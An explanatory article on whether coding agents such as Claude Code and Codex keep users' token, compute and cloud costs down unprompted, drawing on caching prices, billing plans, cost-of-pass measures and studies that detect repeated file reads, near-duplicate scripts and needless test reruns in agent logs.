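# Do coding agents save users' compute and money when nobody asks them to?

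## What a coding agent spends and who pays for it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing actions, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer types a request such as "fix the login bug", and the agent may then take dozens or hundreds of steps without further instruction. The model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, running a test suite takes processor time, and a single command can rent a server. The user or the user's employer pays for all the steps the agent chooses.

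Many requests don't mention cost. Unprompted economy means keeping costs down when neither the user nor the agent's standing instructions have mentioned them. Judging whether an agent does this requires knowing what the money is spent on, and most of the model bill results from the way agents work.

### The agent loop

A program called the harness gives the model its tools, its standing instructions and the record of earlier steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle ends when the model returns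 a final message.

The model keeps no state between requests, so the harness resends everything with each one. In Claude Code, for example, each request includes the standing instructions, the project notes, and every earlier message and tool result, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. If the agent opens a file at step 3, the harness includes its contents in every later request, whether or not the agent needs them again.

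Providers measure this text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Let S be the number of tokens in the fixed opening of the prompt, g the number that each step adds to the record, and N the number of model calls. Call number k then carries S + (k − 1)·g tokens, and the sum over all calls is:

Total input tokens = N·S + g·N(N − 1)/2

With S = 10,000, g = 2,000 and N = 40, the fixed opening accounts for 400,000 tokens and the growing record for 1,560,000, for a total of 1.96 million. The last prompt is only 88,000 tokens, so nearly all of the total is repeated text. Doubling the run to 80 calls raises the total to 7.12 million tokens, 3.6 times as much. These totals are realistic. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real repository issues, and counted an average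 of 3.7 million tokens per issue.

The formula leaves out compaction, which harnesses use to stop the growth. When the record passes a set length, both Codex and Claude Code replace it with a summary. This makes later prompts shorter, but the model has to read the long record once more to write the summary.

### What caching does to the price

Prompt caching is a discount on text that the model processed in an earlier step. It covers only the part of the prompt that exactly matches the earlier prompt, counting from the start. If the harness only appends text, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for everything except the new text. If something near the beginning changes, the provider must reprocess everything after the change. For this reason, Bolin treats even the order in which Codex lists its tools as affecting cost. An early bug shuffled that order and caused cache misses.

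Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long coding runs, at $4 per million input tokens. Writing to a five-minute cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading from it costs $0.20. In the 40-call run, the harness writes 88,000 tokens to the cache once and reads the other 1,872,000 from it. Caching cuts the input bill from $7.84 to $0.81. Output is billed separately at $20 per million tokens, with or without caching.

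Suppose the agent runs a test suite at call 20 that it had no reason to run. The prompt for the extra call includes a 48,000-token record. The result then stays in the prompts of the remaining 21 calls, which adds another 42,000 tokens in total if the step contributes the usual 2,000. The table shows the effect on the input bill at the Opus 5.5 price, with two variations.

| Case | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
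|---|---|---|---|
| The 40-call run | 1,960,000 | $7.84 | $0.81 |
| One needless test run at call 20 | +90,000 | +$0.36 | +$0.03 |
| The same, with a log that adds 10,000 tokens | +258,000 | +$1.03 | +$0.10 |
| The same as the 2,000-token case, but the tests outlast the cache | +90,000 | +$0.36 | +$0.26 |

A single short test run costs almost nothing once caching works. Long logs cost more because every later call includes them, and a log that appears earlier is included in more calls.

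Slow tests add to the bill in a different way, by letting the cache expire. The cache's five-minute lifetime runs from the start of the request, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, and Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns about agents that wait on a tool for longer than that. After the cache expires, the next call has to write all 50,000 tokens of the record again at $5 per million. One needless six-minute test run therefore adds about a third to the task's input bill, not counting the cost of the machine that runs the tests.

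Caching lowers the price of repeated tokens but not their number. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. The number of tokens billed still grows quadratically, though cached tokens on Opus 5.5 cost a twentieth of the normal price. Sepidband and colleagues also distinguish money spent from tokens processed, and report that 98% of the tokens in their Haiku runs were cache reads.

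### Five kinds of cost

A coding agent creates five kinds of cost. The most visible is model tokens. The others are computing time on the user's own machine or on continuous-integration (CI) servers, which rebuild and retest code after each change; rented cloud resources such as servers and databases; calls to other paid services; and the cost of running the code the agent delivers, which the user keeps paying long after the session ends.

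The agent's information about these costs depends on what the harness puts into the prompt. In Bolin's account, Codex's prompt lists which folders the model may write to, when to ask for permission, the current working directory and the type of command shell. The list includes no price, budget or billing plan. Anthropic's servers return token counts to the harness with every response. Claude Code converts these counts into a dollar estimate when the user types a command, and Anthropic cautions in its cost documentation that the estimate uses list prices and may differ from the actual bill. The estimate reaches the model only if somebody, or the harness, copies it into the prompt.

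| Cost | What the agent can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The length of the text in its own record | The running total, the price, any discount |
| Local or CI compute | How long a command took, if the output includes the time | The price of a CI minute, other jobs in the queue |
| Rented cloud resources | The type and number of machines it asked for | The invoice, and charges after the session ends |
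| Other paid services | Each call it makes, and list prices if it looks them up | Contract prices, the remaining quota |
| Running cost of delivered code | Speed and memory use on test data, if it measures them | Real traffic and the production bill |

The amounts differ widely. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs a cent, as much as reading 50,000 cached tokens with Opus 5.5, and the search results are then added to the record like any other output. A session on its hosted agent service costs $0.08 an hour while the agent is running. Rented hardware can cost far more. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) priced a machine with four high-end graphics processors at $16 an hour, which comes to $2,560 for 160 working hours and $10,752 for 28 days of continuous use. An agent that starts such a machine for an afternoon's work and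 does not shut it down can cost its user more than months of ordinary token use.

### Subscription or metered billing

Whether a needless test run costs a user money depends on how they pay for the agent. Claude Pro and Max subscribers pay a fixed fee that includes Claude Code up to a usage limit. Members of a company's Team or Enterprise plan draw on an allowance that refills over a five-hour window and a weekly one. For these users, extra tokens use up the allowance faster but don't change the bill. Customers who connect through an API key or a cloud provider pay for every token. Subscribers who run out of allowance mid-session can buy usage credits, and then they pay for extra usage too.

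The agent often lacks information about which of these arrangements applies, but the harness may have it. Claude Code requests a one-hour cache for the main conversation under a subscription, then switches to a five-minute cache, which is cheaper to write, once the user pays by usage. Some of the savings a user sees therefore come from the harness and would occur with any model, even one that chose wasteful steps.

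Even if it doesn't know the billing plan, an agent should avoid needless steps, because doing so saves allowance under one plan, dollars under the other, and the user's time under both. The plan matters more when the agent has to trade one resource for another, for instance by using more reasoning tokens to avoid renting a larger machine.

Metered billing is also spreading. Landymore reports in *The Economics of Using AI to Churn Out Code Are Looking Worse* that GitHub announced it would move Copilot, its coding assistant, to usage-based charges.

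### How large the bills are

Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, with 90% of users below $30 per active day. An older version of the same documentation, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6 per day, with 90% of users below $12. Anthropic changed the figures in April 2026, according to Landymore. The figures don't show whether the increase came from more hours of use, more agents running in parallel, more expensive models or less careful agents.

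Spending is also very uneven. Mint cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showing that the top 1% of its customers spend about $7,450 per employee per month on AI of all kinds, while the median customer spends $11.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging staff to adopt them with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by total use. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026). By August its AI costs were falling while use still rose, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). Neither the overspending nor the later savings is good evidence of how efficiently agents use tokens. Uber had rewarded heavy use, and its chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that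 the company had since brought down its cost per token, which doesn't measure how many tokens an agent needs for a task.

Peng, Lin and Lee followed one developer who worked on a company's production code for 28 days, using Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The agent made 31,901 requests, each with about 480,000 prompt tokens, and 99.3% of the prompt tokens came from the cache. The company paid $8,785. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost $77,059, so caching cut the bill by 88.6%. Even at the discounted rate, reading tokens from the cache cost $7,601, or 87% of the bill.

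This developer's bill is not typical. It is at least 35 times Anthropic's monthly figure, the agent ran around the clock, partly unattended, and the models were set to their maximum reasoning effort. But the case illustrates that a bill can change a lot even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. At the current price of Opus 5.5, the same token counts would cost about $3,990, less than half the original bill.

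Token counts are a better measure than dollars, but they also mislead when the work differs. In a later 28-day period, the same developer used another harness, Opencode, with the openly available GLM models on the company's own hardware. This setup produced a similar amount of new code, about 80,000 lines against 76,000, and used one-seventeenth as many tokens. But about 75% of the commits (saved changes) in the GLM period were repairs, against 46% in the Claude period, and the Claude period had a larger share of big changes. The model, harness and hardware also all changed at once, so Peng and colleagues make no claim about any single factor, and the comparison doesn't show whether either agent was economical.

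### The question in exact terms

Bills alone are not enough to judge whether a coding agent is thrifty without being asked. That requires looking at tasks where neither the user nor the harness has mentioned cost, and where the agent could have found a cheaper way to complete the task to the same standard with the tools and information it had, then checking whether it took that way.

All three conditions are needed. If the prompt contains a budget, a low bill may reflect that instruction rather than a habit. If no cheaper way exists, a high bill is due to the difficulty of the task. If the agent could not have found the cheaper way, the excess comes from a limit on its ability or information. Sepidband and colleagues give an example in which this last condition is in doubt. Claude Code resolved one issue in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. After they added tools that map a function's control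 flow and a procedure for using them, it needed 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. The second run shows that the task can be done with a fifth of the tokens, but the agent did not have those tools in the first run. An agent that reruns an unchanged test suite on unchanged code could have avoided the rerun, because the result is already in its own record.

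## Deciding which spending counts as waste

Most steps are harder to judge than a rerun of unchanged tests. If an agent opens six files and finds the bug in the sixth, it had no way of knowing beforehand which file contained the bug. Counting the first five reads as waste would penalise the agent for searching.

Spending is wasteful if the agent could have spent less with the same chance of an acceptable result, and if it could have recognised this at the time. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on agent costs, Liu and Li (2026) call a run misaligned if a feasible alternative achieves at least the same utility at lower cost, or higher utility at no greater cost. This is a formal counterpart to the first condition, but their definition has no condition on what the agent knew.

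That omission matters for tests. Liu and Li measure what a step contributes by replacing it with a neutral one and checking how the result of the run changes. A test suite that passes contributes nothing by this measure, because the agent would have delivered the same code without it. But the reason to run tests is that they might fail. A judge should therefore compare the paths using what the agent knew when it chose between them.

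| Step | Cheaper path available? | Same chance of an acceptable result? | Could the agent tell? | Waste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a passing suite on unchanged code | Yes, use the earlier result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading ten files in ten calls when one call could fetch them all | Yes, use one call | Yes | Yes, if it knew it needed all ten | Yes |
| Running the suite for the first time after a patch | Yes, skip it | No | – | No |
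| Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant | Yes, skip it | Yes, in hindsight | No | No |
| Taking 50 calls where better code-mapping tools would allow 17 | No, the harness lacks the tools | – | – | No |

### When one more test is worth its price

For a single test, the comparison fits into one inequality. Let p be the probability that the result changes what the agent does next, L the loss that the change would avoid, and c the price of running the test. The test is worth running if:

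p × L > c

The six-minute test run in the caching example added $0.26 to the input bill, and $0.14 for the machine brings c to $0.40. If the agent has just written a patch, and there is a 5% chance that the suite exposes a defect that would later cost the user $50, the expected saving is 0.05 × $50 = $2.50, about six times the cost of the test. Running the test would save money on average at any probability above 0.8%.

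Suppose the suite passes and the agent runs it again without changing anything. If the tests always give the same result on the same code, p is zero, and the second run wastes $0.40 however expensive a defect would be.

Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, are the exception. They may depend on timing or a network connection, for instance. Suppose a test fails, the agent estimates a 30% chance that the failure is a fluke, and hunting for a bug that doesn't exist would cost $3. A rerun is then worth 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, which is more than the $0.40 it costs, and rerunning only the failed test would cost even less. A rerun can also make sense if the code is the same but a library, database or setting has changed.

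The probability p is the chance that the test result changes the agent's decision. If the agent would deliver the patch whatever the result, the test has no value to the agent. Liu and Li describe Calibrate-Then-Act, a method with the same logic, in which an agent makes a tool call only if the information it expects to gain would change its next action. They also cover methods that stop repairing a patch once the expected gain from another round is too small. That gain should often be compared with what a fresh attempt would achieve for the same money.

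The agent rarely knows any of the three numbers exactly. It often can't see the price, the user knows the loss better than it does, and it has to guess the probability. Its confidence is a poor guide. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) examines whether a model's uncertainty about its code can serve as a proxy for correctness, and concludes that weak uncertainty signals do harm when they alone decide whether the model revises the code. The experiments concerned revisions rather than skipped tests, but they give little support for skipping a test because the agent is confident.

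The inequality is most useful when rough numbers are enough to show which side is larger. In the patch example, the test would still be worth running if the probability were a third of the estimate. When the two sides are close, a judge should not call either choice wasteful.

### Tokens, money and waiting time

The $0.40 includes token charges and machine time but not the time the user spends waiting. Tokens, money and time don't always fall together, and one can fall while another rises, so a saving in one is weak evidence of a saving in the others.

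Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested RTK, RTK-ML and Headroom, three add-on programs meant to reduce how much a coding agent has to read. They gave Claude Code 103 tasks in seven repositories, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. They ran each task with Claude Code alone and with each add-on, in random order and from identical fresh copies of the repository, and compared the amounts Anthropic billed. Their analysis covers 2,848 runs, 712 for each of the four set-ups.

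| Set-up | Tool-output tokens removed | Change in bill (95% interval) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | – | – | 96.2% |
| With RTK | 1.3% | −2.7% (−5.6 to −0.1) | 96.4% |
| With RTK-ML | 38.4% | +6.8% (+2.8 to +11.3) | 97.5% |
| With Headroom | Not measurable | +48.4% (+42.3 to +55.0) | 97.8% |

RTK-ML removed 38% of the text that tools returned, but the bill went up. Tool outputs accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, while cache writes and reads made up about 80%, so the cut could save little more than 1%. With RTK-ML, the agent also made its first edit almost a full turn later and went back to searching more often afterwards. Each added turn resends the whole record, and the extra cost in later phases was about four times what the shorter search results had saved. Weinberger and Hozez treat this as an observed pattern, not a proven cause.

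The runs averaged only about 4.5 turns, so the fixed opening of the prompt made up most of the cost. In the 40-call run described earlier, the growing record made up four-fifths of the input, so shorter outputs could save more there. But Weinberger and Hozez found no consistent saving in a separate set of long sessions either. RTK made no clear difference, an earlier build of their own system cost 6.5% more, and Headroom cost 60.9% more. Both work for the company PointFive, and they configured every set-up themselves. Outside vendors did not check the configurations.

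Headroom had a very different effect on Codex. Over 40 pairs of runs, the estimated cost fell by 12.5%, and the agent solved 39 of 40 tasks both with and without the add-on, but the time to finish more than tripled. A user who leaves the agent to work overnight would benefit from the saving, but for a developer who waits for each answer, the delay would probably outweigh it.

### The price of a solved task

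Agents often differ in how many tasks they solve as well as in what they charge. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine the two:

Cost-of-pass = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If attempts are independent and an agent succeeds 40% of the time, a user needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average to get one success. Suppose this agent costs $0.60 per attempt and another costs $1.00 but succeeds 80% of the time. The first agent's cost-of-pass, its average cost per solved task, is $1.50, while the second's is $1.25, so the first is more expensive despite its lower price per attempt. If an agent never succeeds at a task, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

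Weinberger and Hozez observed a similar reversal in a small experiment in which a model had one attempt at each of 29 Go programming tasks. Compressing the background material lowered the cost per attempt by 17%, but the model solved two tasks instead of five, so each solved task cost 2.08 times as much. With so few successes, the difference could be chance, and they present it as an illustration of the mechanism.

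*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool use outside coding, shows the same effect with well-known models. It tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting tool. The table gives its costs and success rates for three of the models, along with the cost-of-pass calculated from them. The last column adds a hypothetical $5 for a person to check each attempt.

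| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost-of-pass | With a $5 check per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $0.634 | 73.8% | $0.86 | $7.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.452 | 42.6% | $1.06 | $12.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.028 | 34.5% | $0.08 | $14.57 |

Gemini costs less than Kimi per attempt but more per solved task. DeepSeek costs far less than either per solved task, even though it fails about two times in three, because cost-of-pass counts a failure only as the price of another attempt. That is reasonable if an automatic test catches every failure and the user can discard the result. If a person has to check the work, DeepSeek becomes the most expensive of the three. Liu and Li warn that current evaluations don't track whether savings on the agent shift costs to human reviewers.

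Companies sometimes divide spending by the number of code changes instead, which is a much weaker measure. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, matched five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with the engineers' commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. When an engineer's token use doubled, commits rose by only about 10%. But in 89% of the evaluations of a coding agent in a company survey, technical staff said they had also used it that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning. A high cost per commit can therefore reflect useful work that doesn't produce commits.

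### Why low spending is not a goal in itself

Skipping a check saves money every time and does harm only occasionally. In the patch example, an agent that never runs the test saves $0.40 per patch, and 19 times out of 20 nothing goes wrong. Over 100 patches, it saves $40 but lets through about five defects that cost the user $250. A judge who compares the bills from a handful of runs would probably prefer this agent. Comparing success rates as well may not correct the judge's mistake, because the tests used for grading can miss the same defects.

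E-Bench gives some evidence that low activity can be a bad sign. Across 33 combinations of model and domain, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of +0.57 between tool calls and success rate. Within each of the three domains, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.89. The tasks required agents to find hidden information before changing anything, and agents that made few calls had often acted too early. But stronger models may both search more and succeed more, so the correlation doesn't show that a weak model would improve by making more calls.

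When Zheng and colleagues let the agents write code that made many calls at once, the correlation reversed, falling to −0.36. The average number of calls per task dropped from about 60 to 16, yet every model's success rate rose. The agents still gathered the information, but in fewer steps. A low call count can come from skipping work or from doing the same work more efficiently, so a judge has to look at what the agent left out.

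Batching calls into fewer turns also saves resources when the number of calls stays the same. On a subset of 265 E-Bench tasks, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each made about 60 calls per task without writing code, but Grok took 30 turns and GPT-5.5 took about 13. Across the full benchmark, Grok used 1.12 million tokens per task, while models that made at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million. Cost alone would not reveal this wasteful pattern, because Grok's tokens were cheap enough that it cost $0.50 per task, compared with $1.79 for GPT-5.5.

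More effort isn't always worth paying for either. Erol and colleagues found that asking a model to revise its answer, or taking its most common answer from several attempts, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on arithmetic, mathematics and knowledge questions, where the model had no test suite to run, so their results are little evidence about whether running tests on code is worth the cost.

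Users also differ in what they want to save. Agarwal and colleagues describe engineers' time as a larger cost than the tokens they use. If a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour sits idle during the six-minute test, the wait adds $6 to the $0.40 cost of running it. The total of $6.40 exceeds the $2.50 that the test is expected to save. If the agent works overnight, nobody waits, so the test costs only $0.40 and is clearly worth running. The agent can often avoid the idle time by letting the developer read the patch while the test runs.

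A user who says nothing about cost has not asked for the lowest possible bill. Liu and Li record resource use, money and risk separately. Adding waiting time gives a cautious standard for such users, under which a step is waste if another path would have been better on one of these four measures and no worse on the others. Rerunning a test when the earlier result is still valid is waste by this standard, because reusing the result would save tokens, money and time without adding risk. Choosing a faster, more expensive machine is not, because the cheaper one would take longer and some users would gladly pay to avoid the wait.

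## Finding repeated reading, scripts and tests in run logs

Repetition is easy to find once a run has ended. The log of a run, or trajectory, contains every action with its output and token counts, so a program can compare each step with earlier steps. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote such a program at Purdue University and applied it to 1,200 trajectories in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*.

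The trajectories come from 300 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. Four agents attempted each task once. One was Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main model and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for its subagents, separate sessions that take over part of the work. The other three used Mini-SWE-Agent, a small open-source harness in which the model works only through shell commands, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. Sonnet 4.6 ran in both harnesses, so we can distinguish the effect of the harness from that of the model.

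### How the detectors work

Claude Code's logs contain named tools such as Read and Edit, while Mini-SWE-Agent's contain only shell commands. To make the logs comparable, Hu and colleagues gave every step one or two of 18 labels, such as reading source code, changing code to fix the issue, or running existing tests. Fixed rules labelled about 93% of the steps, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. Each detector then examines only the steps with the relevant labels.

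Subsumed retrieval means reading code that an earlier read returned in full. The detector flags a read of at least five non-empty lines if the output of an earlier read contains all of them. If an agent prints lines 1 to 200 of a file and later prints lines 80 to 120, the detector flags the second read. It would not flag a read of lines 180 to 220, because the earlier output contains only about half of them.

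Similar script generation means writing a near-copy of an earlier script instead of editing or reusing it. Agents write many short scripts to reproduce a bug or inspect a value. The detector removes blank lines and comments, ignores scripts with fewer than five lines left, and measures how much two scripts overlap with the Jaccard similarity of their sets of lines, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

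The similarity of two scripts is the number of lines that appear in both divided by the number of distinct lines across the two. Suppose a 23-line script and a 29-line script share 21 lines, and neither repeats a line. They have 23 + 29 − 21 = 31 distinct lines, so their similarity is 21/31 = 0.68. The threshold is 0.60, so the detector flags the later script. If they shared only 18 lines, their similarity would be 18/34 = 0.53, and the detector would not flag it. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting 20 pairs of scripts per agent by hand. Below it, matches often shared only generic set-up code.

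Test re-execution means running the same tests again without a new patch. The detector divides the run into windows, starting a new one whenever the agent changes the code to fix the issue. Within each window, it groups runs of the same tests, even if the commands or output filters differ. It then flags all but the last run in each group. If an agent writes a patch, runs a login test three times, changes the patch and runs the test once more, the detector flags two of the four runs.

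Hu and colleagues calculated the cost of a flagged action by counting the tokens in its reasoning, command and output, then adding the charges for resending those tokens in later calls. They left out the cost of resending the rest of the record in the extra call that the action required.

### How common the three behaviours are

| Agent and model | Tasks with a flagged action | Flagged actions per task | Cost share: reading | Cost share: scripts | Cost share: tests | All three |
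|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0% | 4.67 | 5.01% | 1.02% | 0.83% | 6.86% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.3% | 8.50 | 8.42% | 9.57% | 3.17% | 21.16% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 98.0% | 14.72 | 7.88% | 8.85% | 5.39% | 22.12% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 96.7% | 11.68 | 11.41% | 7.91% | 3.43% | 22.75% |

With the same model, the flagged share of the cost was three times as high in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code, so a log from one harness is poor evidence of how economical the model is. Claude Code did better mostly on repeated reading and scripts, some of which its tools and built-in instructions discourage. Hu and colleagues found no built-in instruction against rerunning unchanged tests, and the two harnesses had similar numbers of flagged test runs, with 2.09 per task in Claude Code and 2.51 in Mini-SWE-Agent.

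The three behaviours cost little on tasks of this size. The average task in Claude Code cost $0.52, so together they cost about 3.6 cents, and the repeated tests alone cost less than half a cent.

Repeated tests are also concentrated in a minority of runs. Half of the Claude Code runs had none. Of the 149 that had any, 39 had at least six flagged test runs and 8 had at least ten. Counts that high were more common with MiniMax-M3, which had at least ten in 50 of its 300 runs.

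In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found a similar concentration on 24 smaller coding tasks. A judge rated the redundant checking in 2,801 runs without seeing which prompt the agent had received. About 57% of the runs had none, while 8% reached the highest level. The median cost of those 8% was 18 times that of the runs with none, and they were no more successful. But they made only 2.5 times as many tool calls, so the extra checks probably don't explain the whole difference in cost. The comparison also pools several models and two harnesses, and the cost per solved task differed 5- to 30-fold between the harnesses. In the longest loop, an agent reran a passing test suite six times, but this is weak evidence of unprompted behaviour because Weinberger and Hozez report it among the effects of prompts that asked for unusual certainty.

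### One run in detail

In one of the Claude Code runs, the agent fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, where calling `none()` on a combined database query did not return an empty result. The three behaviours accounted for 17.25% of the cost.

Repeated reading made up 6.96%. After a subagent explored the code, the main agent read 20 lines of one file and 85 lines of another that the subagent had already read. Subagents return a summary rather than the code itself, so the main agent did not have those lines in its record.

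Similar scripts made up another 7.10%. The agent wrote four test scripts of 23 to 29 lines, with 21 lines in common. It changed the scripts in response to problems such as a missing database table, so it had a reason to run each new version. The detector counts the whole action, even though the only unnecessary part was writing out the 21 common lines again.

The remaining 3.19% came from tests. The agent ran the same test eight times with `python -m django test`, and each time the command failed because it couldn't find a module. The agent then looked at how Django organises its tests, found the project's own test runner, and used it to run 31 tests, which all passed. The detector keeps only the last run in a group, so it flags all eight failures, even though the agent needed the first one to learn that the command was wrong. It was very unlikely to learn anything new from the other seven.

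If the eight runs cost about the same, the seven avoidable ones made up 2.8% of the task's cost. Adding the output tokens for the retyped lines still leaves the total far below 17.25%. A judge therefore has to read the flagged steps to determine how much of the flagged cost was avoidable.

### Why agents repeat tests

Hu and colleagues identify three common causes. One, seen in the Django run, is that the agent doesn't know how a project runs its tests.

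Agents also sometimes rerun tests to recover output they didn't save. In a run on SymPy, a mathematics library, MiniMax-M3 ran the same test eight times within nine steps, each time with a different filter or keyword search on the output. The test failed because of an incompatibility with Python 3.9, but the filtered output never included an explicit error. The agent found the cause only after setting its patch aside and running the test again. Each rerun was reasonable given the missing information, but the agent could have avoided most of them by saving the full output once and searching the saved copy.

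The third cause is stalled reasoning. In another Django task, Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent wrote a patch that left one test failing. The agent recognised that this test checked for the old behaviour, which it had to remove to resolve the issue, but it could not decide whether it was allowed to change the test. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without writing another patch, until it reached its step limit and the task failed.

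Hu and colleagues don't report how many reruns each cause accounts for, but the gaps between runs give a rough idea. In Claude Code, 73% of the flagged test runs were one step away from the neighbouring run of the same test, which fits an unknown test runner or lost output. Fewer than 2% were ten or more steps away, compared with 19% for MiniMax-M3. Long gaps fit stalled reasoning better.

Other studies find that the test environment causes many of the failures. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, classified the tests that Claude Code and Codex ran after their first edit. Between 15% and 34% ended in environment errors such as missing modules. For Codex, these errors were more than twice as common as genuine test failures. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, traced some errors to the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode, Kimi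 Code CLI and OpenClaw started the shell in the wrong Python environment, which caused failed imports and repeated attempts in many runs. A model could have stopped retrying sooner, but it could not have avoided the first failure.

### Telling indifference from missing knowledge

A repeated step in a run log is evidence that an agent doesn't save compute or money unprompted only if the agent already had the result and a way to avoid the repetition. Even then, the log can't show directly whether the agent is indifferent to waste.

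| Repeated step | What the agent lacked | Evidence of indifference to cost? |
|---|---|---|
| First failed test command in an unfamiliar project | The right test runner | No |
| The same command again after the same error | Nothing it needed in order to stop | Yes |
| Rerunning a test with another output filter | The part of the output it had cut off | Partly, since it could have saved the output |
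| 40 test runs with a known cause of failure | A decision about what to change | Weak, since the main fault is in the reasoning |
| Main agent reads code that a subagent has read | The code itself | No |
| Rereading code after an edit that gave no confirmation | Knowledge of whether the edit had worked | No |

The last two rows cover a large part of the flagged reading. In Claude Code, half of the flagged reads were of code that only a subagent had read before. In Mini-SWE-Agent, each model made between 274 and 374 flagged reads immediately before or after a patch, compared with 56 in Claude Code, whose editing tool shows the changed code. In one case, Qwen-3.5 Plus tried to change a function with a shell command that failed without an error message. It read the function again, saw that nothing had changed, and made the edit another way. The detector flagged this useful read because the text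 was the same as before.

Some repeated tests are harder to justify. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes a case where the user asked an agent to run a test file once. All 38 tests passed, and the agent then ran the same command again, with the same result. The second run took only a quarter of a second, so it cost almost nothing, but the agent had no missing output to recover or error to explain.

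In a simple count, useful reruns can look like wasteful ones. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) includes a run in which an agent used the same test command four times while the number of failures fell from 16 to 3, then 1, then 0. Each result gave the agent new information. Hu and colleagues' detector allows for such progress when the agent changes the patch between runs. But it labels changes to test files separately, so it could flag the first three runs if the agent was correcting the tests. It also doesn't start a new window when the agent sets a patch aside to check whether a failure existed before it, although the code is different. If the detector is used on other kinds of work, both kinds of change should start a new window.

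### When fewer flagged actions cost more

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a better search tool would reduce repeated reading. They gave the agents CodeGraph, which indexes a repository's functions and classes and the connections between them, so an agent can request a function by name instead of searching through files. They ran this test on 200 other SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The table shows the changes for Claude Code.

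| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reads per task | −84% | −76% |
| Model calls per task | −20% | −23% |
| Total tokens per task | −2% | −0.4% |
| Haiku subagent calls per task | 4.81 to 0 | 11.03 to 0 |
| Cost per task | +8.3% | +12.2% |

Flagged reads fell by more than three-quarters, but the cost rose on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Only the increase on Pro was larger than the normal variation between runs would explain. The success rate changed little.

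The bill rose for two reasons. First, each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary read or search, so making fewer calls did not reduce total tokens. Second, the agent stopped using its Haiku subagents, so Sonnet, which costs three times as much per token, processed nearly all of the text. The lack of subagents probably also explains much of the fall in flagged reads, because half of those in the original runs repeated a subagent's reading.

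CodeGraph produced no reliable savings for Mini-SWE-Agent with any of the three models. With MiniMax-M3 on SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose by 28% because the agent still ran its ordinary searches in addition to the CodeGraph queries.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they cut off agents' internet access. The agents kept trying to install packages they could no longer reach and produced much more output, but a smaller share of it counted as waste. This was because the judge model rated many of the retries as reasonable when the agents made them.

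The bill can also fall by more than the flagged cost. Across CodeGraph and two sets of written advice for the agents, Hu and colleagues found that each percentage-point change in flagged cost came with a change in total cost of about 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. One likely reason is that skipping a step also avoids resending the record and any reasoning about the result. So a count of flagged actions can show where to look for waste, but anyone judging whether a change saved money has to compare total cost and success rates.

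### What the detectors miss

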